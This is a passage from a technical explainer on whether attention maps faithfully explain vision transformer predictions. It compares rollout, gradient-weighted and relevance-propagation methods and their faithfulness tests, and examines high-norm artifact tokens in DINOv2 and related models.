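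Finally, the map isn't specific to a class. The model computes its attention weights before the classifier produces scores, so a photograph of a dog and a cat has the same map for both labels. In CLIP, the map stays the same whatever sentence the user compares with the image. Because the weights are never negative, the map also doesn't show whether a patch counts for or against a class.

### A debate that began with text

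Before ViTs existed, researchers on language models were already debating whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors for the classifier. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

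For film reviews, attention had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of removing single words. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the correlation was lower with the BiLSTM because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text.

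Next they shuffled the attention weights 100 times per text, leaving everything else alone. The output often hardly changed, even where one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. In one negative review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. In some cases, changing the attention did change the output. This happened when a model correctly found signs of diabetes in a hospital record, probably because a few words were enough to reveal the diagnosis.

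Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not the conclusion they drew from altering the attention weights. A trained part of the network computes these weights, and Jain and Wallace had overwritten them by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any model would produce the altered weights. An explanation can also be true even if a second one exists.

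Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible, using one set of parameters for all texts. This worked, though the effect was smaller than in the search. On film reviews, the new model was as accurate as the original, and its attention diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.69.

They then used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without context. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The original weights contained useful information about the words. This held for three of the four datasets, but on records of anaemia patients the adversarial weights did just as well.

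They distinguished *plausible* explanations, which make sense to people, from *faithful* ones, which reflect what the output depends on. Attention can be plausible without being faithful, and they agreed that their adversary should make researchers wary of treating attention as the only faithful explanation. However, such adversaries may be harder to find for some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to get different attention.

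### What carries over to images

The worry about mixing applies fully to ViTs, because their tokens exchange information in every layer. The shuffling result is harder to apply to them. A BiLSTM classifier has one attention layer just before the output, while ViT-Base has 144 heads whose effects build on one another, so shuffling the weights in all of them would change the model far more drastically.

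Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, took a ViT-Large pre-trained as an MAE and fed its attention weights to a new network that learned everything else from scratch. The new network reached 85.1% on ImageNet, compared with 83.0% for a network trained entirely from scratch and 85.7% for fine-tuning the pre-trained model. The pattern of which tokens attend to which is therefore valuable. But this experiment transferred about 10 million weights per image, from all layers, whereas an ordinary attention map keeps 196 numbers.

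Attention transfer also doesn't work for every model. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 ViT families. Transfer failed for four families, with students scoring up to 5.1% below the baseline without transfer. These students could match the teacher's attention but couldn't make good use of it, and they succeeded only when their architecture matched the teacher's. This supports Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that attention weights belong to the network that computes them.

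For images too, two explanation methods can be about equally faithful but differ in plausibility. Ayyar and colleagues compared several methods on photographs of Mexican buildings, including some with records of where people had looked. Their own method, which combines attention across layers and keeps only unusually large weights, did about as well on the deletion test as the relevance-propagation method AttnLRP (0.323 and 0.315 respectively, where lower is better). But its agreement with human gaze was 0.773, compared with 0.615 for AttnLRP.

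### Attention as a stand-in for measured influence

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, provide a more direct test. They wanted to find images where a ViT relies on something other than the object, such as a watermark. Their main method removes one patch token at a time and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls:

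$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

They then computed a score by dividing the influence of patches outside the object's bounding box by the influence of those inside. One version uses the average influence in each region, and the other uses the maximum. A score above 1 means the patches outside matter more.

This takes 196 extra runs of the model per image, whereas the first run already produces an attention map. Kang and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores from attention maps and from Grad-CAM, then correlated them with the originals. They used three versions of ViT-B/16 and nearly 39,000 ImageNet images.

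| Images | Score | Attention: supervised | Attention: DINO | Attention: MAE | Grad-CAM: supervised | Grad-CAM: DINO | Grad-CAM: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models correct | Maximum | 0.308 | 0.613 | 0.288 | 0.213 | 0.331 | 0.201 |
| All three models correct | Average | 0.228 | 0.806 | 0.329 | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| At least one model wrong | Maximum | 0.235 | 0.591 | 0.395 | 0.101 | 0.285 | 0.266 |
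| At least one model wrong | Average | 0.168 | 0.825 | 0.584 | −0.006 | 0.035 | −0.001 |

Attention is a decent substitute in DINO, at least for the average score, but a poor one in the supervised model, where the attention-based score accounts for about 5% of the variation in the measured score (a correlation of 0.228). Grad-CAM did even worse, despite its good record at locating objects.

The correlations in this comparison use one score per image, so two maps could highlight different patches and their scores could still correlate. Removing single tokens also underestimates the importance of redundant patches. If five patches of grass all support the prediction "sheep", removing any one of them may not change the output.

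In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the measured influence but replaced the bounding box with the most-attended patches. With the best choice of how many patches to include, the average scores correlated with the originals at 0.67 to 0.84 across the three models, while the maximum scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.57. For the supervised model and the MAE, attention served better as a rough object detector than as a measure of influence, while for DINO it served better as a measure of influence. Letting attention define the object is also risky when looking for spurious cues, because if the model attends to a watermark, the watermark counts as part of the object. Kang and colleagues recommend treating attention maps as qualitative visualisations rather than faithful measurements.

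### What a map is good for

The best-supported use of attention maps is finding objects without labels, provided the model's maps do outline objects. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes methods that average the maps from DINO's heads and threshold the result to get a mask. Others start from the most-attended patches and expand to related ones. These methods don't require the map to explain a prediction, and anyone can check the masks against hand-drawn outlines.

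Researchers can also use a map to form a hypothesis with little effort. If a head in a bird classifier attends strongly to the water, the researcher can remove those tokens and see whether the score for "waterbird" falls. Per-head maps are the better starting point, ideally weighted by the length of the transformed values. This weighting takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the value vectors.

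## Do rollout, gradients and relevance propagation give better explanations?

A last-layer attention map leaves out the earlier layers, the skip connections, the value vectors and the class being explained. Several methods include some of these, and the resulting maps score higher than the raw map on most tests. Weighting attention by its effect on the class score seems to help more than combining layers does. It's harder to say how good the improved maps are, because the tests also have problems.

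### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traced attention back through all layers to the input tokens. Let $W_\ell$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. If you ignore everything except the attention weights and the skip connection, the layer turns the tokens $V$ into $V + W_\ell V = (W_\ell + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W_\ell + I$ adds up to 2, so they halved it and multiplied the results across layers:

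$$A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

The [CLS] row of the product is the new map. Take two layers and two tokens, [CLS] first and one patch second:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.58&0.42\\0.30&0.70\end{pmatrix}$$

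The last layer's attention map gives the patch a weight of 0.1, but rollout gives it 0.42. Most of that (0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38) comes from information that moves from the patch to [CLS] in layer 1 and stays there through layer 2. The other 0.04 comes from information that moves directly from the patch to [CLS] in layer 2.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, recorded the change in the prediction, and compared these changes with the final [CLS] weights. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, they compared the maps with gradients instead, and all correlations were low (0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout).

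Rollout accounts for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, and partly for the skip connections. It ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, and it gives the same map for every class. It also assumes that attention and the skip connection have equal weight, but Raghu and colleagues found that the real ratio changes a lot through a ViT and differs between [CLS] and the patches. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states evolve.

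Depth is also a problem, because each matrix in the product takes averages and multiplying twelve of them tends to even out the differences between patches. In the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, rollout on ViT-B/16 was very stable, with a sensitivity of 0.090, but its maps were nearly flat.

### Weighting attention by the class score

To make the map depend on the class, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the class score $y_t$ with respect to that weight. They set negative products to zero, averaged over heads, and accumulated the result from the first layer to the last:

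$$\bar A = \operatorname{mean}_h\Big(\Big(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A}\odot A\Big)^{+}\Big), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The update is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I + \bar A$, so this is rollout with different weights and without halving the sum.

The gradient accounts for the value vectors, which attention weights alone leave out. A head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, so the derivative of the score with respect to $A_{ij}$ is $g_i \cdot v_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to that output. Multiplying by the weight gives $g_i \cdot (A_{ij}v_j)$, which estimates how much the weighted value vector raises the score and depends on both the vector's length and its direction.

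Suppose a head gives a dog patch a weight of 0.3 and a cat patch 0.5. For the class "dog", the gradients are 2 and −1. Multiplying the weights by the gradients gives 0.6 and −0.5, and the map keeps only positive products, so only the dog patch remains. For "cat", the gradients are −1 and 2, the products are −0.3 and 1.0, and only the cat patch remains.

Setting negative products to zero discards evidence against the class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) proposes BiCAM, which keeps evidence both for and against the class. The paper tested explanations by removing patches in both orders, least important first and most important first, and taking the difference between the areas under the two curves. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.38 and rollout 0.27. All such methods rely on a gradient, which describes small changes, and they cannot resolve anything smaller than a patch. The MLPs also affect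 the explanation only indirectly, through the gradient.

*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach beyond classifiers, using gradients of attention weights to make a separate map for each word that a vision-language model generates.

### Propagating relevance backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the inputs, working backward one layer at a time. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so each relevance value is a share of the class score.

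Transformers complicate relevance propagation. At a skip connection, two numbers such as 101 and −100 may add up to 1. A relevance of 1 then splits into 101 and −100, which preserves the total but makes the shares useless. When attention weights are multiplied by values, the standard rule assigns the full relevance to each factor, so the total is not preserved.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, rescaled the shares in both cases so that they add up to the incoming relevance and neither side's total exceeds it. They then used the relevance of each attention weight, $R^A$, in place of the weight itself:

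$$\bar A = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\Big(\Big(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A}\odot R^{A}\Big)^{+}\Big)$$

They multiplied these matrices across layers, as in rollout. The result depends on class $t$ in two ways, because the relevance starts at that class and the gradient is of its score. Their simpler 2021 rule kept the gradient but dropped the relevance.

In both versions, the final map still comes from a product of attention-like matrices. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead propagated relevance through the whole network to the input, including the MLPs and the computation of the attention weights. When attention multiplies values, each side gets half the relevance. For the softmax, which turns scores $x_i$ into weights $s_i$, they derived

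$$R^{\text{score}}_i = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Attention scores of 2 and 1, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If all the relevance (1) belongs to the first weight, AttnLRP assigns 2 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.54 to the first score and −0.27 to the second, because raising the second score would take weight away from the first token. The remaining 0.73 goes to a constant term that belongs to neither score. Unlike the earlier methods, AttnLRP can therefore record evidence against a class and explain why a patch received attention. In ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues had to add a noise-reducing rule for the linear layers.

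*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the relevances assigned by the equal split depend on how a programmer writes the computation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the inputs receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Yet in both cases, setting any one of the inputs to zero changes the output by 24.

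They also compared LRP variants with the effect of removing single words from BERT's input. On short film-review excerpts, AttnLRP's scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the measured effects, compared with 0.52 for an older variant that holds the attention weights fixed and propagates relevance only through the values. But when they removed words cumulatively in both orders, AttnLRP scored slightly higher, 0.83 to 0.79. On longer reviews, the two variants had nearly equal correlations, and the older one scored higher on the cumulative test. These results come from a language model, so they don't settle which variant is better for ViTs, but they show that two reasonable tests of faithfulness can disagree about the same maps.

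### How can anyone tell which map is right?

Nobody has a list of the patches a ViT relied on, so researchers test explanations indirectly. The deletion test removes the patches ranked most important first, and the model's score should fall quickly. It can also run in reverse, removing the least important patches first, and the score should stay high for as long as possible. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most important patches first, so a faster recovery is better.

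Another option is to compare the map with an object mask drawn by a person. This measures plausibility, since the mask does not depend on the model. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly. A method that always outlines the most prominent object would score well for any model, even one with random weights. *DAVE* (2026) therefore reports the share of a map inside the object's bounding box separately from pixel-deletion results.

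The result of a deletion test does depend on the model, but part of the drop in the score may occur because images with deleted regions differ from those the model was trained on. Retraining the model on masked images is one way to address this, but the test then evaluates a different model.

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) compared three rankings of the pixels in a photograph of a linnet: Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, raw attention, and random numbers. With each ranking, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered ViT-B's confidence by more than 0.9, and it stayed down as they removed more. The three confidence curves were nearly the same, and so were the scores calculated from them. In larger experiments, random maps beat some published methods, including Chefer and colleagues', on the usual metrics. Integrated Gradients was the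 best method on three metrics that remove important pixels first and the worst on one that removes them last.

Their alternative, called SaCo, removes only one group of pixels at a time. It sorts the pixels by importance into ten equal groups and replaces each group in turn with the image's average value. It then checks every pair of groups. If the group with the higher importance $s$ also causes the larger drop in confidence, the difference in importance counts positively, and otherwise negatively:

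$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

If three groups with importance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 cause drops of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.10, the first group causes a larger drop than either of the others, which adds the differences in importance, 0.3 and 0.5, to the score. The second group is rated more important than the third but causes a smaller drop, which subtracts their difference of 0.2. The score is 0.6 out of a possible 1, and random maps average zero.

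The table lists Wu and colleagues' results alongside deletion results from Chefer and colleagues, who measured ImageNet accuracy while masking the most important pixels first. The weighting in the last two rows is gradient times relevance in the deletion column and gradient times attention in the SaCo column.

| Map | Area under deletion curve, % (lower is better) | SaCo (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
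| Last layer's attention | 24.0 | 0.18 |
| All layers (rollout) | 20.1 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, weighted for the class | 18.0 | 0.38 |
| All layers, weighted for the class | 17.0 | 0.46 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, and weighting the last layer helps more than adding the other layers. This is the best evidence that the repairs work, because the second test is much less vulnerable to the collapse that makes the first unreliable.

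SaCo, like the removal of single tokens, underestimates redundant evidence. Its ranking of methods also depends on the number of groups. With five groups, Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method scored 0.57 and ATTCAT, another method that uses attention and gradients, scored 0.32. With twenty groups, ATTCAT was ahead, 0.36 to 0.29.

Other metrics are even less reliable. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures and found that faithfulness correlation, the random-pixel test, was indistinguishable from noise throughout. This test had already been inconclusive in the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues. *HiLRP* also found that no earlier attribution method was reliable on all families of ViTs.

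### The choice of mask can decide the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the choice of replacement for a deleted patch matters. Their model classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. It used a DINOv3 vision transformer (a successor to DINOv2) to process each slice and a second transformer to combine the slices. The researchers compared seven explanation methods on 116 test samples.

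They deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced the pixels with black, white or the darkest value in the image, though the black and white values lay far outside the range of real scans. The fourth, attention masking, left the pixels alone and stopped the other tokens from attending to the deleted patches. The table gives the area under the confidence curve (lower is better) for four class-specific methods and a random ranking.

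| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM (attention weighted by gradients) | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method looks about as good as a random ranking, except HiResCAM, which looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all four clearly beat the random ranking. A researcher who tested with only black patches would have concluded that none of these methods works.

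Grad-CAM did well here but poorly in Chefer and colleagues' deletion test, where its area under the curve was 34.1%, worse than raw attention. They applied it to the last layer's attention weights, whereas the usual adaptation for ViTs uses the patch tokens, so the name "Grad-CAM" can refer to quite different methods.

Poolpol and colleagues also pointed out that most comparisons are unfair, because deletion tests record the score of one class, which favours methods that use the class. They made class-agnostic versions of the gradient methods by averaging the maps over all three classes and using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, gradient attention rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409 and Grad-CAM from 0.336 to 0.475. The last layer's plain attention scored 0.407 and ordinary rollout 0.413. So most of the gradient methods' advantage came from using the class, and combining layers brought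 no gain.

Averaging may have weakened Grad-CAM for other reasons, and Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their construction is the best. The classifier was also right only 57% of the time. A faithful map should reflect what even a poor model does, but the methods may rank differently on a more accurate model.

### The case for filtered attention maps

If plain attention does about as well as gradients without class information, cleaning it up may be worthwhile. Ayyar and colleagues did this with RFEM, which runs rollout separately for each head and computes the mean and standard deviation of each result. Values a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean become 1 and all others 0. The final map adds up the heads, each weighted by its largest value before filtering, so a head with a sharp peak isn't diluted by eleven flat ones. A class-specific version first multiplies the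 attention weights by their gradients.

On the photographs of Mexican buildings, filtering improved on rollout in both faithfulness and plausibility:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Agreement with human gaze (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.702 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 0.773 |
| RFEM, class-specific | 0.282 | 0.807 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.615 |

The deletion scores varied between images by about 0.15 to 0.19 (one standard deviation), so the smaller differences mean little. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Ayyar and colleagues measured the gap between the results of removing the least relevant regions first and removing the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored highest at 8.69, followed by class-specific RFEM at 8.33 and plain RFEM at 8.05, while a random map scored 0.02. Plain RFEM came close to AttnLRP without using the class and took 12 milliseconds per image instead of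 90, so it is a good choice for inspecting thousands of images quickly.

RFEM has a flaw similar to the one You and colleagues found in AttnLRP. RFEM multiplies head 3 of one layer by head 3 of the next, for example, but heads are numbered arbitrarily. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their output matrices, leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can change RFEM's map.

The filter also assumes that rare, very strong attention marks the regions that matter. Attention artifacts are also rare and very strong, so they would pass the threshold and appear at full brightness.

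## What are the high-norm tokens found in large vision transformers?

Researchers began to study attention artifacts because DINOv2 was unexpectedly worse than DINO at finding objects without labels. It scored 35.3 when Darcet and colleagues used it with a method called LOST, while DINO had reached 61.9. DINOv2 had beaten DINO on most other tasks, often by a wide margin. When Oquab and colleagues trained linear models on frozen patch tokens to label the regions of scenes from the ADE20K dataset, the largest DINOv2 model reached an average overlap with the correct regions of 49.0%, compared with 31.8% for DINO. Its error in estimating depth in indoor photographs was 0.344, compared with 0.555 for DINO.

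### How LOST finds an object

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, designed LOST for DINO. It represents each patch by its key vectors from the last attention layer, joined across heads. LOST assumes that patches of one object have positive dot products with each other and negative ones with the background, and that the object covers less area than the background. It then works in three steps:

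1. For each patch, count how many patches have a dot product with it of at least zero. The patch with the lowest count is the seed.
2. Take the 100 patches with the lowest counts and keep those whose dot product with the seed is at least zero.
3. Add up every patch's dot products with this group and keep the patches with a total of at least zero. The connected region around the seed is the object, and its bounding box is the output.

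Suppose 40 of 196 patches show a bird and 156 show sky. Each bird patch has a count of 40 and each sky patch has a count of 156, so the seed lies on the bird. Step 2 selects the 40 bird patches and 60 sky patches, then drops the sky patches.

The score, called CorLoc (correct localisation), is the percentage of images where the box matches a labelled object, meaning that the area of their overlap divided by the area of their union exceeds 0.5. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, DINO scores 61.9, compared with 45.8 for boxes drawn from its best attention head.

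LOST depends heavily on the seed. If the vectors of a few sky patches no longer resemble those of the rest of the sky, the counts for those few patches may fall below those of the bird patches, and the search then starts in the sky instead of on the bird. DINOv2's 35.3 was even lower than the 42.0 that Siméoni and colleagues got from VGG-16, an older CNN trained with labels.

### A small group of very long vectors

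Darcet and colleagues compared the norms (lengths) of the output patch tokens in DINO's ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2-g, the largest DINOv2 model. The DINO model had no outliers. In DINOv2-g, most tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but a small, separate group had much higher norms. The researchers set a cut-off of 150, which 2.37% of tokens exceeded. That is about six of the 256 patch tokens DINOv2-g produces for a 224-pixel image.

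In the 40-layer DINOv2 giant model, these high-norm tokens, or outliers, began to stand out around layer 15, and only after a third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes from Tiny to giant, only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had them. This size limit is specific to DINOv2, since Darcet and colleagues also found outliers in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. They saw no artifacts in a large MAE.

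"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compared each patch with its four neighbours right after the patch embedding, before attention had mixed in information from other patches. High-norm tokens tended to occur on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as those in a plain background. A model can probably discard the content of such a patch without losing much information, because the neighbouring patches contain nearly the same content.

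Image content only partly determines where high-norm tokens appear. In the official DINOv2 model, they were more common in some columns of the image than in others, which produced vertical stripes. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the way the training code shrank the grid of position embeddings. Correcting this removed the stripes, but high-norm tokens were still more common near the edges, where photographs usually show background.

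### What the probes found

Darcet and colleagues then used linear probes to test what the outliers store. The first probe predicted each token's position. It was exactly right for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of outliers, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 patches. If a probe can't recover a token's position, the model has probably overwritten the position embedding. A second probe reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal tokens and 25.23 for outliers.

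These results suggest that outlier tokens have lost local information, but the loss may be smaller than it appears. Each task used a single linear model for both normal and outlier tokens, and only about one token in forty is an outlier. The model therefore mainly fits the normal tokens and could do badly on outliers that store position in a different form.

To test for global information, they picked one token per image at random and trained a classifier to recognise what the whole image showed from that token. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent on four datasets.

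| Token | Aircraft models | Car models | Bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One normal patch | 17.1 | 10.8 | 18.6 | 65.8 |
| One outlier | 79.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 69.0 |
| [CLS] | 87.3 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 86.0 |

Telling aircraft types apart takes details such as tail shape and the number of engines, which a single patch of sky or fuselage doesn't contain. A classifier that reaches 79.1% accuracy from one background token must therefore be using information from elsewhere in the image. The choice of token hardly affects this result, as the standard deviation over random choices was 0.5 points.

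The gap on ImageNet is only 3.2 points, but it was larger in a later test. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports probing accuracies for DINOv2-L of 84.5% from an outlier, 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image and 85.6% from [CLS]. The central patch is a tougher comparison than a random one because it is more likely to show the object.

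Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim that these tokens store global information, but they can't show whether later layers retrieve it.

### High attention without high norm

Darcet and colleagues treated artifacts and high-norm tokens as the same thing. In March 2026, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* repeated much of their study with more models and distinguished the two. It plots both attention maps and feature maps, which show the norms of the output tokens before the final normalisation. Bright spots in the feature map are high-norm tokens by definition, but a patch can receive a lot of attention without having a high norm.

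In DINOv2-g, the attention maps and feature maps look nearly identical, so the original study could use "high-attention" and "high-norm" interchangeably. In DINOv2-L, the attention maps have strong artifacts, but the feature maps are much cleaner. The paper therefore calls these patches high-attention tokens rather than high-norm tokens.

The difference may depend on where researchers measure the norm. The last layer computes its attention weights from the tokens that enter it, whereas the feature map shows the tokens that leave it. Jiang and colleagues followed the largest patch norm through DINOv2-L and found that it rose sharply about three quarters of the way through, then dropped in the last layer's output. They had to identify outliers one layer earlier because the outliers were hard to tell from other patches at the output. A patch in DINOv2-L can thus have a very high norm when the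 model computes the last attention weights and a much lower one in that layer's output. The disagreement between the two maps therefore doesn't show that the artifacts never had high norms.

Tokens also differ in their query, key and value vectors in the last attention block. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* shows that some DINOv2-L tokens have unusually long keys and unusually short queries and values. Like the separator tokens in BERT, these tokens may draw a lot of attention but contribute little. The pattern varies between models, and in OpenCLIP-B the tokens with high output norms have short keys as well as short queries and values.

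A model's patch tokens can also be misleading even if none of them has a high norm. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* checks whether the patch most similar to [CLS] lies inside the object's bounding box. It did in only 45.3% of images for DINO's ViT, which has no high-norm tokens, compared with 71.1% for a ResNet trained by the same method. So DINO's clean norms and attention maps don't guarantee that each token describes its own patch.

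### Outliers in small models

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* also finds that outliers do not require a model with more than 300 million parameters. OpenCLIP-B has a clear second group of high-norm tokens, and its norms are higher than those of the much larger OpenCLIP-H. DINOv2-B has a narrow distribution of norms with almost no tail.

DeiT3-S (the small DeiT-III model) is a less clear case. Most of its tokens have norms between 200 and 900, with a tail up to about 1,400 but no separate high-norm group. The paper counts it among the small models with outliers, but an appendix describes the pattern as noise rather than clear artifacts. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) also reports high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small. Whether the model has outliers depends on whether a long tail is enough or outliers must form a separate group.

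A norm cut-off chosen for one model can't simply be reused for another. A threshold of 150 would make nearly every token in DeiT3-S an outlier, while Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The 2026 paper instead takes the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model. This rule can be applied to every model, but it also labels tokens as outliers in models that have none, such as DINOv2-S, which serves as a contrast here.

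The next table gives the paper's results for six models. The distance is the average error in the predicted position, in patches, so lower is better. Swin and PVT have no [CLS] token, so the last column uses the average of all tokens for them.

| Model | Exact position, %: normal | Outlier | Distance: normal | Outlier | ImageNet class, %: normal | Outlier | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
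| DINOv2-g | 45.48 | 7.60 | 0.67 | 7.41 | 50.04 | 68.33 | 81.56 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05 | 19.18 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 55.61 | 57.00 | 74.81 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53 | 7.05 | 4.29 | 3.88 | 69.18 | 78.96 | 81.08 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76 | 8.19 | 3.87 | 6.38 | 59.22 | 69.48 | 75.77 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 | 13.38 | 2.67 | 2.59 | 74.12 | 76.16 | 82.01 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84 | 100.00 | 1.21 | 0 | 69.29 | 63.54 | 80.89 |

The ImageNet results support the original account for the plain ViTs. Outliers scored about 18 points higher than normal tokens in DINOv2-g and about 10 points higher in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B. In DINOv2-S the gap was only 1.4 points, as expected for a model without real outliers. In the first three models, but not in DINOv2-S, the patches under the outliers also resembled their neighbours more than other patches did.

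The position results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper concludes that position is also harder to predict from outliers in the smaller models, but in OpenCLIP-B the probe was more accurate on outliers (8.19%) than on normal tokens (6.76%). Only the distance between the predicted and true positions fits the conclusion. For outliers it was 6.38 patches, which is worse than the 5.35 a probe would get by always guessing the centre of the image. Both results could be true if OpenCLIP-B's outliers favour a few positions near the edge, because a probe that guesses those positions would sometimes be exactly right and otherwise far off.

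In DeiT3-M, outliers had slightly lower accuracy than normal tokens but a smaller average distance. The probe did poorly even on the normal tokens of DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B, so those tokens held little position information to begin with. DINOv2's training rewards patch tokens for keeping local information, so the drop from 45.48% on normal tokens to 7.60% on outliers in DINOv2-g is much stronger evidence that outliers lose position information.

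Pixel reconstruction gives more consistent evidence. The error rose from 337 for normal tokens to 926 for outliers in DINOv2-g, from 801 to 1,506 in DeiT3-M and from 573 to 984 in OpenCLIP-B. It also rose from 383 to 522 in DINOv2-S, which has no real outliers, so picking the tokens with the highest norms seems to account for some of the difference.

### Swin and PVT

Swin and PVT reduce the number of tokens from stage to stage, and their high-norm tokens behave differently. In Swin-S, these tokens cluster on meaningful regions instead of being scattered across the background. They scored slightly higher than normal tokens on ImageNet and had a lower pixel error (3,687 compared with 3,945), but were less accurate on exact position. The paper suggests that Swin concentrates details of appearance in a few tokens and spreads position information more evenly, but the differences are small, and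 the high-norm tokens did slightly better on average distance.

PVT-b2 has only 25 million parameters but a clearly separate group of high-norm tokens. Probes predicted ImageNet classes and pixels less accurately from these tokens than from normal ones, but predicted their position correctly every time. The paper attributes the position result to PVT's convolutions, which mix neighbouring positions in every block and so preserve spatial information. It also reports that accuracy rises steadily as the tokens selected are restricted from the top half by norm to the top 2%.

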